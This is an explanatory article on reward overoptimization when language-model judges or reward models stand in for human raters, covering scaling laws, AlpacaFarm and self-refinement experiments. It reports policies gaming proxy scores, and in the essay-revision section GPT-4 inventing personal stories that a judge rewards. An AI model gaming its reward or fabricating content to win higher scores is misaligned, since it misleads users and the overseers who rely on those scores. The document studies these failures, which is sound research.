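# Overoptimization curves when a language-model judge is the proxy and human raters are the gold standard

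## Proxy, gold standard and the overoptimization curve

Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising a score after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers of language models run into it because they have no formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so they optimize a proxy that scores most ordinary text correctly and some other text incorrectly. In recent years the proxy has often been another language model, which grades answers in place of a person. Developers have to measure how far they can optimize a model against such a grader before human readers like the results less, and the best-known measurements concern an older kind of grader.

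### Proxies, golds and judges

The policy is the language model being optimized. The proxy is the score that the optimization raises, and the gold standard, or gold, is the measure the experimenter treats as true quality. An overoptimization curve plots both scores against the amount of optimization. Typically the proxy score rises throughout, while the gold score rises at first, then flattens and falls.

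The classic proxy is a scalar reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to give the higher number to the one a labeler preferred. A language-model judge instead grades responses by generating text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reprints a typical judging prompt, which contains instructions on what to value, the user's question, two answers, and a fixed format for the verdict. He attributes the growing use of such judges to the cost of human preference data, and says they tend to score lower than scalar reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

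A judge can serve directly as the proxy, with its grade for each of the policy's answers used as the reward. Developers can also fine-tune the judge on preference labels first, which pulls its grades toward those of whoever supplied the labels. Or they can have the judge label a large set of answer pairs once, train a scalar reward model on those labels, and optimize the policy against that model. The policy can then exploit both the scalar model's errors in copying the judge and the judge's own errors about what people prefer.

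Human raters are the gold standard that matters most for a chatbot or a summarizer, but they are slow and expensive. Experimenters who cannot afford them often substitute a gold judge, a stronger or independent model that never supplies the reward. For problems with known solutions, they can use an answer key. Fluent wording does not affect whether an answer matches the key, but a key measures only correctness, and most writing has no key. A gold judge can score open-ended writing, but it may share some of the proxy's errors. If a policy exploits a shared error, both scores will rise even though a human reader would see no improvement.

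Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy before anyone optimizes against it. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong or bad answers that the judge accepts. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the judge scores a randomly drawn good answer above a randomly drawn bad one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike the false-positive rate, AUC depends only on how the judge ranks answers, not on its threshold for accepting them.

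A judge with a low false-positive rate can still reward mostly wrong answers if correct answers are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts 95 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so 84% of the answers that training would reward are wrong. The 5% rate also applies only to the starting policy's mistakes, and it rises as training shifts the policy toward mistakes the judge accepts.

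### Measuring the amount of optimization

The usual horizontal axis is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and the starting model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)], with the responses y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If a policy samples only from outputs that hold half of the starting model's probability mass, and keeps their relative odds unchanged, its divergence from the starting model is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Each further halving adds another 0.69 nats, so 4 nats corresponds to restricting the policy to about 1/55 of the original probability mass. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, researchers often use its square root, d.

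Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize and involves no training: draw n responses from the starting model and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Its divergence has a closed form. Rank the starting model's responses by proxy score and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in that ranking. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and so

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

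Eight draws give 1.2 nats, 64 give 3.2 and 512 give 5.2. The cost in samples therefore grows exponentially with the divergence.

This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although researchers treated it as exact for years. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and showed that the bound is close to the truth when no two responses tie and each single response is improbable. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. A judge's scores can also cap the divergence. If a judge answers only "accept" or "reject", accepts a tenth of the starting model's responses, and the sampler breaks ties at random, the divergence under best-of-n can never exceed log 10,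 or 2.3 nats.

Other methods change the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and raises the probability of those that score above a learned estimate of the expected reward. It uses clipping to limit how far one update can go. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the learned estimate and compares each response's score with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Online direct preference optimization (online DPO) samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has a judge or reward model pick the better one, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

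### The curve with human raters

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported the rise and fall with human raters before anyone had fitted a formula to it. The team trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries as the proxy. To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained policies with PPO under KL penalties of different strengths, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with ones written by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more of it, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices. One of the overoptimized policies had a KL of 250, while the two final policies, trained against a later reward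 model, had KLs of 14 and 18.

They also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws, again with human preference as the gold standard. When they optimized for ROUGE, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimized for the learned reward models. A better proxy therefore seems to delay the peak and raise it.

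These are few points for a curve, because human judgments are noisy and each point requires many of them. Even with careful training and supervision, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Each point on a curve takes 2,500 comparisons to estimate a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point.

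### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a reward model as the gold standard because the effects are small, human labels are expensive, and fitting a law takes many measurements. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had built it for its instruction-following model InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. The researchers reserved a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and measured the gold reward model's score throughout.

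The gold standard in this design is a scalar reward model throughout. It costs almost nothing to query, and its scores are correct by construction. The design therefore does not measure any gap between the gold model and what people actually want, which Gao and his co-authors name as the main limitation. They also acknowledge that the proxy and gold models, as reward models of the same family, may be more alike than a reward model and a person.

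The gold score followed a different formula for each method of optimization:

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data for each method and proxy. Roughly, α describes how much optimizing against the proxy improves the gold score at first, and β describes how fast that benefit declines. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

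Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero gives both peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0 gives d = α/(2β), where the gold score has risen by α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mislabels the distance α/(2β) as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0 gives d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score has risen by βd.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The peak lies at d = 2, which is 4 nats, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147. For reinforcement learning take α = 1 and β = 0.5. The peak is at d = e, or 2.72, which is 7.4 nats. The constants are invented for illustration, but the shapes are those of the fitted laws:

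| d | KL (nats) | n for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 4,400 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.23 |

Best-of-n loses its gains as fast as it made them, and at d = 4 the selected responses are no better than a single random draw. The decline is much slower under reinforcement learning, where with these constants the gain reaches zero only at d = 7.39, a KL divergence of 55 nats.

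### What moved the peak

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit all sizes, so larger proxies did better only because β was smaller. The peak's location depends exponentially on 1/β, so a small drop in β can move it far. With α = 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

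Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by present standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

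The usual guard against overoptimization is a KL penalty, a term in the reward that penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early. This result surprised many practitioners, though the researchers suspected that it was sensitive to training settings.

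Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models. Their gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences for the AlpacaFarm simulator, and they flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. Under PPO, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly lowered the final gold score, roughly as stopping too early would. They got better results by training five copies of the proxy from different random seeds and rewarding the policy with either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a term for disagreement. Combined with a KL penalty weight of only 0.01, either rule prevented the decline without a notable loss in gold score.

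KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already moved. The two methods look much more alike when compared by proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that human labelers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be of similar quality at equal reward, although the PPO policy had the larger KL.

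Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold score rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each unit of proxy score, which is always positive. A decline therefore requires another kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where a rule that used to hold, such as "longer answers are better", no longer does.

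Fresh labels should help with errors of this sort. If the developer divides an optimization run of length d into k equal stages and retrains the proxy on new gold labels before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same across stages. Gao and colleagues left testing this to future work.

### The 2026 revision

The 2022 laws have no term for the amount of preference data. More comparisons gave better gold scores, and below about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies barely beat chance, but α and β did not vary with data in any tidy way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, put the data into the law itself. With M comparisons to train the proxy and a divergence budget of K nats, the attainable gain in gold score grows, up to constant factors, as

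√min(log M, K).

The reasoning treats optimization as a search for the best of many random draws. Suppose gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K nats of a starting model whose output probabilities don't depend on those scores can gain at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a response that appears in none of them has an expected gold score equal to the mean. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses in the data scores about σ√(2 log 2pM) above the mean. The lower of the two limits determines the maximum gain.

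The divergence budget should therefore grow like log M, so doubling the preference data justifies only about 0.69 more nats. A developer who goes much beyond that risks optimizing the proxy's mistakes. The law describes the best attainable gain, so its curve levels off where the 2022 curves fall. With an ideally calibrated proxy, whose score is the expected gold score given the data, further optimization would neither help nor harm, but real proxies are not calibrated this way.

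The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. This 500-fold increase in data raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variance in these peak scores with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

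The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence against plain log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy without label noise, the proposed law explains 99.2% of the variance and log M explains 99.0%. With noise, log M fits slightly better. A statistical test distinguishes the two forms only for the two larger proxies without label noise. Aouad and colleagues optimized by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, so the law has yet to be tested with policy training. It has also yet to be tested with human preferences.

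### Why a judge might behave differently

In all these experiments, the proxy was trained on the gold standard's own labels, whether they came from people or a larger model. Its errors come from learning those labels imperfectly, and they shrink with more parameters and more data. An off-the-shelf judge has not been trained on labels from the raters who will eventually assess the policy, so there is no M to put into the formula. Its judgments depend instead on its pretraining, its developer's later training and the wording of its instructions. The bound of Aouad and colleagues assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality, so with M = 0 it allows no gain, which is plainly wrong for a competent judge. Retraining on fresh labels does not apply either, unless someone fine-tunes the judge. A judge trained on a large part of the internet may still assess strange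 responses sensibly where a small reward model fails, or it may make errors that no amount of the usual remedies would reduce.

A judge also has biases. The prompt that Lambert reprints tells the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants affect the verdict, presumably because judges are prone to these biases. If the judge favors length more than the raters do, the difference does not average out like noise. Optimization exploits it from the first nat onward, so the gold score may climb less steeply from the start and turn down for reasons unrelated to how far the policy has moved from familiar text.

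Finally, a judge's grades are coarse. A scalar reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, while a judge that marks out of ten or pass/fail does so constantly. In GRPO, a group of responses with identical grades gives the policy nothing to learn from the reward. In best-of-n, increasing n stops helping once the top grade is easy to find, and the gold score settles at the average quality of the starting model's top-graded responses. The curve then ends in a plateau whose height depends on how many bad responses get the top grade, and an axis computed from n overstates how far the policy has moved. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit as long as some groups still contain a mixture of grades, because a kind of response that the starting model almost never wrote can become common if the judge keeps accepting it.

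## AlpacaFarm: training on human labels and on GPT-4 labels

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with language-model judges, allows a direct comparison because it also ran the same training on human labels. The team built a simulator for researchers who want to develop training methods but cannot pay for human feedback. In the simulator, models from OpenAI's API replace human raters. To test whether its results carry over to training on human feedback, the team tried six methods in the simulator, repeated some with human labels, and paid people to judge the outcome.

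### The pipeline

AlpacaFarm fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with sample answers to produce the starting policy. This model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and an annotator chose the better one. AlpacaFarm then trained a scalar reward model on these 10,000 labeled pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned LLaMA. This section covers the three methods that optimize against the reward model and were run on both human and GPT-4 labels. PPO ran for up to 390 steps on 20,000 further instructions. Best-of-n sampled up to 1,024 answers per instruction. Expert iteration applied best-of-n to new instructions and fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers. In all three, the proxy is the scalar reward model, and a language-model judge affects the policy only through its labels.

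The gold standard is a win rate, the share of the 805 test instructions on which an annotator prefers the policy's answer to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model of similar quality. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The human raters were 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of 25 test questions. The team later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, so the selection of human raters depended slightly on GPT-4's labels.

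Simulated labels came from two sources. One was a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The other was a pool of 13 simulated annotators: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, with different formats and worked examples. One of the GPT-4 prompts told the model to prefer long answers, and another told it to prefer short ones. When the pool labeled training data, the team replaced half of its labels with coin tosses, which flipped a quarter of all the labels. When the pool served as the gold standard, the team left its labels unchanged.

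Human comparisons cost $300 per 1,000, or $3,000 for the training labels and $242 for each model evaluated. The pool cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons as an evaluator and $6 as a source of training labels, because some of the training labels were assigned by coin toss at no cost.

### Three curves

Dubois and colleagues plotted the learning curves in three panels. The horizontal axis shows the average proxy score, whereas Gao and colleagues used KL divergence. Each point is a PPO checkpoint or a value of n for best-of-n or expert iteration.

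| Source of the training labels | Gold standard | Win rate as the proxy score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Human raters | Rises, then falls |
| 13 simulated annotators, a quarter of labels flipped | The same 13, without flips | Rises, then falls |
| One GPT-4 prompt | The same GPT-4 prompt | No decline |

PPO peaked early, after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, both with human raters as the gold standard and in the noisy simulator. The best n for best-of-n was around 16, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. The PPO step counts in the two settings are only roughly comparable, because the KL penalty was ten times larger for human labels than for simulated ones. The human curve is also coarse. An appendix lists nine models that learned from human labels through these methods: PPO at 40, 80 and 200 steps, and best-of-n and expert iteration with n of 4, 16 and 128. If these are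 the points on the human curve, each method has three, which is enough to show a peak but not to locate it precisely.

When GPT-4 was both the labeler and the gold standard, the win rate did not fall with further optimization, and best-of-1024 scored far higher than PPO. Human raters ranked PPO first, with a win rate of 55% compared with 51% for best-of-n. A developer who relied on the GPT-4 curve would have chosen the method that humans rated lower and optimized for too long.

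### Label noise as the explanation

GPT-4 was not a poor judge by the usual test. It agreed with the majority vote of three human raters on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with that majority on 66%. The pool of 13 also scored 65%, and another GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. The annotators differed much more in consistency. Dubois and colleagues measured what they call variance, the rate at which one annotation disagrees with the majority of three others from the same source:

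| Annotator | Variance |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.35 |
| Simulated pool, no flips | 0.26 |
| Simulated pool, a quarter of labels flipped | 0.43 |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |

AlpacaFarm's explanation is that inconsistent labels make a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. GPT-4's labels are consistent enough that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to reproduce them closely from 10,000 pairs.

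An ablation with best-of-n and simulated gold supports part of this. Without flipped labels, neither the single GPT-4 prompt nor the pool of 13 annotators showed any decline. Flipping a quarter of the labels produced signs of a decline with the single prompt and the strongest decline with the pool. Random errors in the labels therefore matter more than differences of opinion among the annotators.

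Flipped labels do disproportionate damage. Suppose 70% of clean labels favor answers with some feature, such as a list. After a quarter of the labels flip, only 60% do. The preference shrinks from 20 points above chance to 10, and measuring it equally well takes about four times as many labels, so 10,000 noisy pairs are roughly as informative as 2,500 clean ones. With so little information, the reward model also learns accidental patterns in the labels. These errors stay fixed after training, so a policy can find and exploit them.

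The noisy simulator's curve resembles the human one partly by design. AlpacaFarm tested flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and chose 25% because it was the smallest rate that produced overoptimization. The experiment shows that label noise can cause a decline like the one seen with human labels, but it does not establish that noise caused the decline with human labels.

Overoptimization does not require label noise either, since Gao and colleagues found it with noise-free labels, as Coste and colleagues point out. In Coste and colleagues' own best-of-n experiments, which used a small proxy and a reward model as gold, an ensemble improved on a single proxy more when labels were noisy. It raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of them flipped. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same setup, including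 a reward model as gold, with 10,000 to 80,000 training examples. The gold score sometimes declined even with clean labels, and the decline was larger with noise and with fewer examples.

AlpacaFarm's reward model was much larger than most of the proxies in those studies, and larger proxies reach their peak later. The GPT-4 curve stops at 1,024 draws, or 5.9 nats, so it may end before its peak.

### What human raters made of GPT-4's labels

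GPT-4 is both the labeler and the gold standard in the GPT-4 panel, so the panel measures how well the scalar reward model copies GPT-4, not whether people like the results. It therefore can't show that GPT-4 labels do not lead to overoptimization, because the policy may be exploiting errors that the two models share.

The agreement figures cannot rule this out. If the same share of people preferred the more popular answer on every pair, a variance of 0.35 would imply that each rater picks that answer about 73% of the time and that a majority of three picks it about 82% of the time. To match such a majority on 65% of pairs, GPT-4 must also pick the popular answer about 73% of the time. Different raters make different mistakes, which tend to cancel over thousands of labels, but GPT-4 mostly repeats its own, and a reward model can learn them. At the other extreme, the same 65% agreement could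 arise if people agreed completely on 30% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. No judge could then do better than 65%, so GPT-4 would have no consistent errors.

Only human raters can tell the difference, and Dubois and colleagues did run one such test. They took PPO policies that had learned from simulated labels and had people compare the answers with Davinci003's:

| Policy | Source of the training labels | Human win rate |
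|---|---|---|
| PPO | Human raters | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | Human raters | 51% |
| PPO, step 30 | Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | None | 44% |
| PPO, step 40 | 13 simulated annotators, a quarter of labels flipped | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's labels raised the human win rate by 6 points, a little over half of the 11-point gain from training on human labels. Each difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so both the 6-point gain and the 5-point shortfall against human labels are probably real. The shortfall is hard to explain by noise in GPT-4's labels, since they were much more consistent than people's. It suggests that GPT-4's labels favored somewhat different qualities from the ones the raters preferred.

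These results come from single checkpoints, so they don't show when human approval peaks. Human approval of the GPT-4-trained policy might have been highest at step 20 and falling by step 30, or it might have kept rising for another hundred steps. There are no human win rates for the later checkpoints that a developer would have reached by continuing to train while GPT-4's scores rose.

The noisy simulator did worse. Its simulated evaluators scored PPO 10 points above the starting model, 46.8% against 36.7%, but human raters saw no improvement. The raters judged the PPO checkpoint that scored best in the simulator, so the simulated curve peaks at a policy that people liked no better than the starting model. When a model serves as the gold standard, the curve can have the right shape and still show an improvement that human raters don't see.

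This is compatible with the paper's headline result, a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulator and the human pipeline. That figure compares rankings of methods, each trained and evaluated in the simulator and then again with people. It supports using the simulator to choose between PPO and expert iteration before paying for human labels, but not deploying the policies trained in it. For policies that will be deployed, Dubois and colleagues recommend a single consistent annotator such as GPT-4.

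AlpacaFarm also examines annotators' biases. Human and simulated annotators both chose the longer answer more than 60% of the time, and average output length grew from 278 characters to 683 after 40 PPO steps on human labels and to 863 after 80 steps in the simulator. The simulated annotators also favored whichever answer came first and answers from the model that powered them. Randomizing the order corrects for the position bias. The preference for their own model's answers may partly explain why the simulated evaluators gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61% and people gave it 53%.

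Human raters are not a perfect gold standard either. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model answered in one sentence. The policy trained on human labels wrote a paragraph calling Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor, and the policy trained on the simulator's labels made up tribes that had settled there around 2300 BC. Dubois and colleagues doubted that any of their training had improved factual accuracy, even where raters preferred the result.

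### Later experiments

AlpacaFarm's models are very old, and nobody seems to have repeated its three-way comparison with human raters on newer ones, though several later experiments cover parts of it.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report overoptimization against a reward model trained on GPT-4 labels. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset labeled by GPT-4, and ran PPO against it. The gold standard was GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, although the paper calls the results human evaluation in places. The policy won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158, while the proxy score kept rising. The drop is small, and the paper gives no error bars for it. But the gold score fell even though GPT-4o is more closely related to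 GPT-4 than human raters are.

Other experiments by Dai's team, which used a reward model as the gold standard, suggest that unfamiliar text is the cause. The team sorted the policy's responses by whether they contained words that the proxy's training data made very unlikely in that context. In one run, with no noise added to the labels, the proxy picked the better response in 76% of comparisons without such words and in 58% of comparisons with them. Responses containing these words became more common as training went on. A reward model can copy a consistent labeler well on familiar text, but the policy moves away from that text during training.

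*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) checks its judge, the small OpenAI model GPT-5-nano, against human ratings. Two of the paper's authors judged 200 comparisons between a PPO policy's answers and reference answers, sampled from all the checkpoints of one training run. They preferred the policy's answers in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Each of them agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of the comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 78%. But the paper pools the checkpoints, and a judge that was too harsh on early checkpoints and too generous on late ones could produce the same totals. Overoptimization against a judge would show up as that excess generosity on late checkpoints.

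Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did plot curves with a judge as proxy and human ratings as gold, though without training a policy. They took summaries that several people had already rated, had GPT-4o score them, and gave more and more weight to the summaries with high GPT-4o scores. Near the starting point, the gain in average human rating follows

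gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL,

which has the same form as the 2022 law for best-of-n, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. A equals √2 times the correlation between judge and human scores times the standard deviation of the human scores. B depends on how good the items with extreme judge scores are, with a correction for skew in those scores. Estimates of A and B from 30% of the items predicted the curve on the other 70% better than A alone did.

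Agreement figures such as AlpacaFarm's 65% are therefore useful mainly for estimating A, the initial slope. Two judges with the same correlation can have different values of B, and even B describes only the first bend in the curve. Choi and colleagues checked their predictions only up to 0.10 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of divergence produced by picking the better of two samples, and they warn against using a negative B to predict a decline. They also trained a policy with direct preference optimization, using a reward model as gold, and it gained only about half as much as reweighting did at the same divergence.

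## Revising essays and prompts against a judge without training the model

A judge's feedback can also change a model's output without changing its weights. In iterative self-refinement, a model writes a draft, a judge grades and criticizes it, and the model revises the draft with the criticism in its prompt. Pan, He and colleagues ran this loop on essays and paid people to grade every draft (*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, 2024). Few other experiments have had both a prompted judge and human raters grade every output in the same sequence of revisions.

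### Five rounds of essay revision

The team started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A single OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge wrote feedback, scored the essay on each rubric item, and then gave an overall score. The author used the feedback and scores to rewrite the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original.

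The author, the judge and the human graders all used the same rubric. It describes what earns a low or a high score for style, depth of reflection, detail, and conventions (grammar and punctuation). Different instructions about what to value therefore can't explain disagreement between the judge and the graders.

The team also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds of the conversation, which made four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, each model produced 92 trajectories.

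For the gold standard, Pan and colleagues hired 23 human annotators, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities, and tested them on essays of known quality. Three annotators graded each essay from 1 to 10 without seeing the conversation behind it. No annotator saw two essays from the same trajectory, so each trajectory needed 18 annotators. This kept them from rewarding a draft merely for improving on the previous one, but it also added noise, because strict graders may have read one draft and lenient graders the next.

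With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores leveled off well below them and dropped in the last round. This differs slightly from the textbook curve, in which the proxy score is still rising when the human score falls, because the judge's scores had already flattened. But a developer who watched only the judge's scores would have seen no reason to stop before the essays got worse.

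Conventions was the only item on which the judge's and the human graders' scores both kept rising. On the other three, the human scores flattened after one revision or fell in the last few rounds. Grammar leaves the least room for interpretation, so one would expect a judge to agree with human graders most closely there.

With GPT-4, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller. The judge still scored the middle drafts higher than the human graders did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

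They also print one full trajectory for each model. In these examples the judge scored originality as a fifth item, and its item scores average as follows:

| Essay | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Revision 1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Revision 2 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Revision 3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Revision 4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Revision 5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The GPT-3.5 essay is about a student who leads a choral speaking team. The judge criticized the original for lacking vivid sensory description and gave it 5 for detail. The first revision mostly swapped words and added almost no detail, yet the judge praised its vivid sensory descriptions and gave it 8. Revision 3 repeated revision 2 word for word, although the author was instructed not to copy, and the judge's average score fell from 8.6 to 8.0. The last two revisions cut the student's closing joke and added general remarks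 about leadership.

The GPT-4 essay began as a page of advice about happiness with no personal stories, and the judge's feedback requested some. The author invented a lonely semester at college and then a friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, and the judge gave full marks on every item. This would be fabrication in a real college application, but the human graders saw each draft alone and could not notice it. Some of GPT-4's better human scores may come from inventions like these. The judge's score also could not rise after revision 3, so in a case like this any later rise in the human scores would automatically narrow the gap between the two.

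### The same judge without the conversation

To separate the effect of the loop from the effect of using a model as grader, Pan and colleagues had the same model grade every essay again without the dialogue history. This offline judge never influenced a revision. The original, online judge read the same essays, so a systematic difference between their scores has to come from the conversation. The gap between the online judge and people splits into two parts:

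online − human = (online − offline) + (offline − human).

With GPT-3.5, the offline scores stayed close to the human scores, so almost all of the gap is in the first part. The revision loop caused the inflation, which model grading alone does not explain.

This fits poorly with one of Pan and colleagues' explanations, that the author and judge share weaknesses and so drift toward text that both misjudge. If that were the cause, GPT-3.5 should misjudge the same text without the conversation too. It seems more likely that the judge's standard changed. After advising deeper reflection, the judge may grade the next draft on how well the author followed that advice.

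The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers, even if the judge saw three. Pan and colleagues conclude that shared context matters more than long context, at least for GPT-3.5, and they call the pattern counterintuitive. The evidence is thin, because each setting has only 23 essays and a gap that is significant in one setting but not in another may still be about the same size in both.

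A judge that supplies rewards in reinforcement learning usually scores each answer without any earlier conversation, as the offline judge did. This experiment doesn't show that such a judge is safe to optimize against, because nobody optimized against the offline judge. A developer who runs a revision loop can easily check the scores with a fresh copy of the judge. This can catch inflation caused by the conversation, but not errors that the model makes with or without it.

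The experiment has other limits. Its models are very old. Each curve has six points, and within one setting each point averages 69 human ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of at least 0.26 points, so a small drop in the last round could be noise. The horizontal axis counts rounds, and nobody measured how far the essays had moved in KL divergence, so the curves can't be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues. The loop also kept every revision, even if the judge's score didn't rise, which makes it a weaker optimizer than best-of-n.

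### How much of the damage comes from rewriting

Pan and colleagues did not run a control in which the author rewrote the essay five times without a judge. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, ran that control on a different task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned pictures of tables into HTML, graded its own output and revised it seven times. The judge saw only the picture and the latest version. The gold standard was a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the HTML matched an answer key in structure and content.

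On 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 for the first output to 0.772 for the last. On 272 tables from more varied documents, it did not change significantly. Kim then removed the judge's feedback and left only a general instruction to improve the output. On the 99 financial tables that both versions of the loop completed, the average loss was the same, so repeated rewriting alone was enough to lower the score.

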